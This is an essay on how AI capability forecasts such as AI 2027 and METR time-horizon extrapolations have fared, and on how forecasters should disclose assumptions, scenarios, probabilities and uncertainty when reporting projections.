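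The scenario came out in April 2025 and placed the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 to 33 months becomes 32 to 51, which moves the period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some of the individual misses were small. The scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% in late September, and calls that remarkably close. The gap was only three percentage points, although under the AI Digest survey's rules the best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

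The forecast was more clearly wrong about how much programmers gained from AI. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down.

In April 2026, however, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI coding had improved faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team's dates barely changed in August.

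METR's findings at Anthropic caused a much larger change in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI has sped up progress about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff moved from about 2030 to 2027. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration a probability of only about 4%. thezvi also expects fast progress but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%.

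The early verdict and the November one can both be right, because the first covers how much had changed by the end of 2025 and the second covers how much AI is speeding up research now. Progress can be behind a forecast's schedule and still be faster than the forecast predicted. But the November figure is much less certain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed of 1.3 times the old rate, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to only about 1.24 times the old rate.

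Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, another prominent forecast, extended trends in computing and algorithms to predict AGI by 2027. Its record is also incomplete. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, was about competition, so its failure is little evidence on whether to dampen a trend.

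### AI at work inside OpenAI and Google

All of these capability scores come from tests. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared forecasts with records of AI performance on real tasks inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

Naam compared these with 80% horizons that he derived from the Epoch index, using the rule that a gain of about five index points doubles the horizon. The derived horizons were about 6 hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and about 9 hours, or 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario expected AI to be doing tasks of several months by this time, which was too high by a factor of more than 100.

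A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work doubled every four months, as METR's does, it would reach today's test level in about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures support this at 80% success but not at 50%.

Some of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three or four. The 16 minutes also depends on Naam's judgment, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Google's data cover only one period, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

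The comparison is also less fair to some forecasts than to others. Kwa and colleagues forecast horizons only on tasks like METR's, so a horizon of minutes on real work at Google can't refute their forecast. *AI 2027* made claims about real research, so the comparison is fairer to it, although Naam grants that its forecasters had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

The people Naam criticizes share some of his doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already written in August that the time horizon has "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting. They don't know which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who infers short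 timelines from benchmark trends, but he adds no new data.

Naam's own sceptical view has yet to be tested too. In September, he calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Noah Smith, his editor for the piece, credits him with foreseeing the boom in solar power, so Naam does not dampen every trend.

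### What so short a record can establish

The half-dozen AI cases overlap heavily. The survey, the grading of *AI 2027* and the S-curve comparison all cover 2025 and early 2026, and the same few companies' models determine the results. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and made nearly every earlier forecast look too slow at once, so the cases are closer to one surprise than to six independent failures of dampening.

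The average error of past forecasts also does little to help predict when a trend will end. Suppose that past damped forecasts of AI were, on average, 30% too low. Raising the next one by about 43% (1/0.7 is about 1.43) would correct for a typical miss, but the forecaster still wouldn't know whether growth stops in 2028 or 2040. Someone who averaged the errors of undamped clock-speed forecasts up to 2002 would have found a small average error and had no warning that the trend was about to end.

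We can put a number on how little a run of successes rules out. Suppose the AI trend has the same chance p of breaking every year, and that it has now lasted seven years without a break. The probability of such a run is

(1 − p)^7

At p = 35% this is still about 5%, the level at which researchers conventionally start to reject a hypothesis. The trend's survival is therefore just about compatible with a 35% chance of breaking each year, which would give it only a 42% chance of lasting two more years. It is also compatible with no chance of breaking at all. Gelsinger could make a better forecast in 2001 than a trend's survival alone allows, because he was looking at how hot the chips were getting.

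## How to report a forecast that rests on an assumption

The record of AI forecasts is too short to show whether forecasters should dampen, so each forecaster must decide whether to. Readers can judge that decision only if the forecaster discloses it. Kwa and colleagues' forecast of a one-month time horizon can serve as an example to follow. They disclosed almost everything in this table, and the last row comes from Whitfill and colleagues' compute model.

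| What the reader needs to know | Kwa and colleagues' forecast |
|---|---|
| Estimation window | Models from 2019 to early 2025, with horizons from 2 seconds to 110 minutes |
| Where the forecast leaves the window | After early 2025 and above 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of a month |
| Curve and scale | An exponential in hours, or a straight line in doublings |
| Dampening, who set it and why | None (φ = 1). Kwa and colleagues chose this because they saw no slowing |
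| Result under a different choice | 2033 instead of 2029, if growth in computing power slows |

A forecaster who dampens a trend should also publish the undamped result. Sometimes the two results are close, and readers can then use the forecast without settling the argument about dampening.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

The demographer Nathan Keyfitz distinguished projections from forecasts in *On Future Population* (1972). A projection works out what follows from stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration, so only an arithmetic mistake can make it wrong. A forecast claims that something will happen, so events can prove it wrong. For example, "if a 16-hour time horizon doubles every four months for two years, it will reach 1,024 hours" is a projection, and it is true even if AI progress stops tomorrow.

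Keyfitz also noticed that demographers publish projections and their readers use them as forecasts. Officials planning a town's schools need a number, and they reasonably suppose that the demographer picked realistic assumptions. In *The Limits of Population Forecasting* (1981), Keyfitz compared old population forecasts with what happened and found that they were informative for about 20 years ahead but of little use beyond 25. He didn't blame demographers for being wrong that far ahead, but he thought they had a duty to tell the public how large their errors were likely to be.

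Climate scientists have long argued over a projection of this kind. The projection, RCP8.5, is a scenario in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Its developers assumed a large population, slow growth in incomes, slow improvement in technology and no new climate policy. Many later studies called it "business as usual", which made it sound like a forecast.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the RCP8.5 scenario requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and they asked researchers to indicate how likely each scenario is. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that the scenario's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the actual total, and they defended it as a tool for planning up to mid-century.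 But a good match up to 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2080, just as the early part of an S-curve is weak evidence about its ceiling. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

RCP8.5's label left out the conditions it assumed, and readers had no probability for them. This criticism holds even if the scenario was calculated correctly.

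Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the developer of the Claude models. In their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32% higher than it would be without AI. They say the scenarios are not predictions, assign them no probabilities, and mark which inputs they measured and which are "scenario assumptions".

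The speed of AI progress is one of the assumptions. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of all work tasks in mid-2026, based on how people use Claude. For 2030 they chose 20%, 30% and 50%. The share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 62.4%, which stands for all cognitive work. They then calculate the growth rate κ that takes the curve from the first point to the second in three and a half years:

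κ = (1/3.5) × ln[ (0.624 − 0.14)/0.14 × m/(0.624 − m) ]

where m is the share chosen for 2030. This gives a κ of about 0.14 a year in the modest scenario and 0.75 in the extreme one. A trend forecaster estimates a growth rate and reads the 2030 level off the curve, whereas Korinek and colleagues choose the level and let it determine the growth rate. All three curves pass through the same point in 2026, so the 2026 data can't favour any of them.

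The extreme scenario is not a maximum either, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and, as Korinek and colleagues note, cannot produce runaway feedback from AI into research.

Despite this careful labelling, the headline of Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* continues "Anthropic sees US GDP soar 32% by 2030". The article explains that the scenarios are not forecasts, but the headline omits that the 32% comes from the most extreme of three scenarios and is relative to an economy without AI. Korinek and colleagues could hardly have prevented this, but it is a reason to put the condition in the same sentence as the number.

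### One curve with an interval

A shaded band around a single curve leaves out the doubt about the curve itself, as King and Zeng warned.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew such bands for AI at work. They took text-based tasks from a US government list of what workers in each occupation do, and had AI models answer realistic examples. People with experience in the occupation then scored the answers from 1 to 9. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, which meant that a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits. Mertens and colleagues then fitted

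log-odds of success = α + δ × release date + β × log(task length)

to the leading models from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Most of the tasks lie in a range where the fitted success rate is between 44% and 67%. Extending the release-date term gives success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks by 2030.

The published 90% intervals reflect only the standard error of δ. They assume that δ stays the same for more than four years after the data end, although the data cover well under two years.

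Mertens and colleagues do several things that other forecasters could copy. They fade each curve where it leaves the range of the data, so readers can see that almost everything above 67% is extrapolation. They also warn that other curves could give materially different dates at high success rates. They tried one, the complementary log-log, and got similar results. But that check changed only how the odds turn into a success rate. Both versions assume steady progress over time, so their agreement is not evidence that progress will stay steady.

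A forecaster can also widen the band to allow for doubt about the model. In its 2013 report, the IPCC called the range containing 90% of climate models' temperature projections only "likely", which on its scale means a probability of at least 66%. It lowered the probability to allow for errors that the spread between models might not capture. The size of the reduction was a judgement, but readers could see it and disagree with it.

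### Is the "upper bound" a finding?

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound and give reasons to expect slower progress. Developers have already increased computing power by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may cost too much. Hardware is approaching physical limits, and algorithms may be improving more slowly than before.

These are fair reasons to expect a slowdown, but they don't show that the past pace is an upper bound. Mertens and colleagues would also have to rule out anything that could speed up progress, such as AI doing more of the research. They can't do that with their data, because δ measures only how fast models improved in the past.

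The paper's March 2026 version, based on about 17,000 evaluations, estimated that the failure rate halved every 2.4 to 3.2 years, depending on the length of the task, and called a continuation of this pace an upper bound. A later version, based on about 61,000 evaluations gathered up to July, estimated a faster halving time of 2.2 to 2.8 years and used that pace as the upper bound instead. The label would have been the same whatever pace the paper had estimated, so it is an assumption by the definition given earlier.

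Calling the projections an upper bound also conflicts with the rest of the presentation, where Mertens and colleagues describe them as their best estimates. A best estimate should turn out too low about as often as too high, while an upper bound should almost never turn out too low. The 90% band also extends above the curve that is supposed to be the bound.

METR's November findings at Anthropic make the label harder to defend, since they suggest that progress at one leading company has nearly doubled in speed. They show that the past pace is not an obvious maximum, although METR used a different measure, so they don't show that success rates on ordinary office tasks will rise faster. The wording "Projection at the past pace, which we expect to be too fast" would keep the warning and make clear whose expectation it is.

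### Scenarios without probabilities

A set of scenarios shows several curves at once, so a reader can see that the choice of curve matters. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four.

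An annex gives the rates behind the scenarios, all set by hand. The results below are approximate and come from applying these rates to software tasks, starting from GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 26 minutes in October 2025 and a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption | 80% horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 52 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 11 hours |
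| Continues | The doubling time stays at seven months | 122 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 28,000 hours, or 14 working years |

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and show what happens if it changes. AI would reach the level of the fourth scenario in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. Few forecasters publish such a check, which is more useful to readers than extra precision in the curves.

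Scenarios can also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. Their stalled scenario levels off at a 50% time horizon of about 4.6 or 7.2 hours, depending on which of the paper's two starting figures it uses. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, and for Claude Mythos Preview were both higher. AI progress could still stall, but probably not at the level in the scenario.

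The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios. Progress slows in two, continues in two and takes off in one. Estimating their likelihood was outside the scope of the work.

Readers who get no probabilities will probably supply their own, and how the scenarios are laid out can influence the probabilities they choose. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people's probabilities lean towards an even split across the options they see. An even split over the OECD's four scenarios gives a 50% chance that progress slows or stalls, while one over the UK's five gives 40%. The number of scenarios was never meant to indicate how likely a slowdown is. For the first edition of the UK set, officials reduced 32 combinations of extreme outcomes to 13, and experts then voted for the five they found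 most diverse and informative.

The range of a scenario set is an assumption too. The first key finding in the UK report is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and they do in all five scenarios. But the office defined the lowest score on its capability scale as systems "substantially more capable" than today's, so every scenario had to show an increase. The office may have good evidence for the claim from its research and its experts, but agreement between the scenarios doesn't add to it. Hobbs and colleagues studied much the same question and included the possibility of a stall.

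Withholding probabilities can also hide information the forecaster has. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, although some experts found the others plausible. This is in the report's text, but a reader who looks only at the chart of four curves will miss it. Nine interviewees were too few to support precise percentages, but a caption could include "most of our experts expected one of the middle two scenarios."

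### Mixtures and conditional surveys

A weighted average of several curves allows for doubt about which curve is right, but the average may not match what any of them predicts. If we give the OECD's slowing and continuing scenarios 50% each, the average horizon in mid-2030 is about 67 hours, although the slowing curve is at 11 hours and the continuing curve is at 122.

An average in hours is also very sensitive to small weights on extreme curves. If we move 5 percentage points of weight to the accelerating scenario, taken equally from the other two, the average jumps to about 1,450 hours. Nearly all of that comes from that scenario's curve, which has only a 5% weight. Averaging in doublings gives about 51 hours. A forecaster who publishes a mixture should therefore publish the weights, the separate curves and the scale used for averaging, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can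 substitute their own.

The Forecasting Research Institute kept these parts separate in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). It asked economists and other groups how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what each would do to the economy. For any outcome, such as economic growth, the pieces combine as

expected growth = Σ P(scenario) × expected growth in that scenario

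The overall figure alone can hide a deep disagreement. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would raise growth to 12%. The second gives it a 50% chance and thinks it would raise growth to 4%. Both expect 3% overall, so an ordinary survey would record them as agreeing, even though their forecasts for growth under rapid progress differ by 8 percentage points.

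According to the institute, its respondents' long-run disagreement was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. A survey that asked only for unconditional forecasts could not have separated these two sources of disagreement.

Only one of the three scenarios can happen, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the other two. Respondents may also interpret "rapid progress" differently from one another, despite the institute's descriptions.

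### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may worry that admitting so much doubt will lose them readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested a version of this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, they presented figures such as the unemployment rate with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Trust fell more when people were told in vaguer terms that the true value might be higher or lower.

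This supports publishing ranges, but the experiments were about facts in the present. A forecaster who dampens a forecast by judgement also has to say that the range depends on an untested choice.

*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which about 1,200 Americans saw predictions about sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case made people more willing to accept the prediction. This effect disappeared when the text also explained that storm surges made the full consequences impossible to predict. People seem more comfortable with uncertainty when they are given its limits than when they are told that nobody knows them.

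That result is awkward for AI forecasters, because doubt about the curve is of the second kind, but it doesn't justify hiding the doubt. If admitting it makes readers trust a long-range AI forecast less, they may be right.

The IPCC uses separate scales for the two kinds of doubt. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, so "very likely" means at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The panel generally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence.

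An AI forecaster could use both scales. "There is an 80% chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours next year" gives the likelihood, and "Our confidence is low because we have few measurements above 16 hours" describes the evidence behind it. Someone placing a bet needs only the likelihood, which should already allow for the thin evidence. The confidence statement is still useful to someone making plans, because a probability based on little evidence could change a lot when METR publishes its next results.

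Probability terms such as "very likely" need a number next to them. In experiments from 2009 onwards, David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's 90% threshold. Readers understood the term better when the number appeared next to it.

Manski calls the opposite practice, making exact predictions from poorly supported assumptions, "incredible certitude". In his best-known example, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated in March 2010 that the health-care reform then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the figure depended on how employers, insurers and patients would react to rules that did not yet exist. Congress needs a single agreed number for its budget procedures, so everyone involved treats the estimate as certain, which Manski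 calls "conventional certitude".

Two of his other types fit AI forecasts well. Wishful extrapolation means applying a result to untested conditions by relying on an assumption the forecaster would like to be true. Duelling certitudes arise when two sides start from different assumptions and each publishes an exact answer. If one forecaster predicts a one-month horizon in 2027 and another predicts it in 2033, their forecasts are duelling certitudes unless both say what they assumed about growth.

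### Can anyone act on four scenarios?

President Lyndon Johnson is said to have told an economist who gave him a range that ranges are for cattle and he wanted a number. Manski repeats the story because it illustrates a common excuse for certitude, but the complaint is serious. If officials hear that AI may level off at today's abilities or surpass people at everything by 2030, they can pick the scenario that justifies what they already wanted to do.

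One reply is that many decisions don't need a precise probability. Suppose a government is deciding how to retrain workers and faces the following costs in billions, including the cost of unemployment.

| Programme | AI progress is slow | AI progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Small, but easy to expand | 1 | 8 |
| Full size now | 5 | 5 |

If p is the probability of fast progress, the expected costs are 20p, 1 + 7p and 5. The small programme has the lowest expected cost for any p between about 8% and 57%, so two advisers who put the chance at 15% and 50% can still recommend the same programme.

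The government can choose even without a probability. Manski often recommends minimax regret, in which the government compares each option with the best one in every scenario and picks the option with the smallest worst shortfall. The worst shortfalls are 15 for no programme, 3 for the small one and 5 for the full one, so the government would again choose the small programme.

Bo Li, deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, made a similar case in April 2026. According to News Ghana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook*, he urged governments not to tie policy to one view of how capable AI will become or how fast it will spread. He recommended policies with high option value, meaning policies that keep later choices open, as the small programme does.

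The Government Office for Science suggests testing each policy against all five scenarios and looking for actions that help in several. Departments can also start from the future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can add their own and see what changes.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AI forecasts with military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance is little help to officials who want to know whether a policy would change that chance.

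Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observations should trigger a change of plan. Their examples are AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. A trigger lets a government act on a slow scenario now and switch later. This works only if there is time to switch, and they accept that events could overtake much of this preparation if the shortest forecasts are right.

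These replies are good, but they don't cover every decision. If the small programme cost 5 billion in the slow case and 15 in the fast one, it would never be the cheapest. The government would then be choosing between nothing and the full programme, and the better choice would depend on whether p is above 25%. Officials would have to guess p themselves, although they probably know less about AI than the people who wrote the scenarios. For decisions like this, giving a rough probability and saying how little supports it is more useful than giving none.

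### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a forecaster uses the earlier illustration of φ and writes: "As AI progress matures, models will complete 223-hour tasks within two years."

"As AI progress matures" sounds like an observation, but it stands for a φ of 0.9 that the forecaster picked by hand. "Will" turns a conditional projection into a forecast. The sentence also leaves out the success rate and the kind of task, and a figure as exact as 223 suggests a precision that the method doesn't have. A better version is longer:

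> "On software tasks, the 50% time horizon is about 12 hours and has been doubling every four months. We have seen no slowdown in these data. As a precaution, we assume that each four-month period will bring 10% fewer doublings than the one before. If so, the horizon will be roughly 220 hours in two years. If the past rate continues instead, it will be about 770 hours."

The first two sentences report findings, the third states the assumption and the reason for it, and the last two give the result with and without the assumption. The paragraph is still a projection. If the forecaster expects the slowdown, it needs one more sentence giving a probability, so that readers can check in two years whether the forecaster was right.
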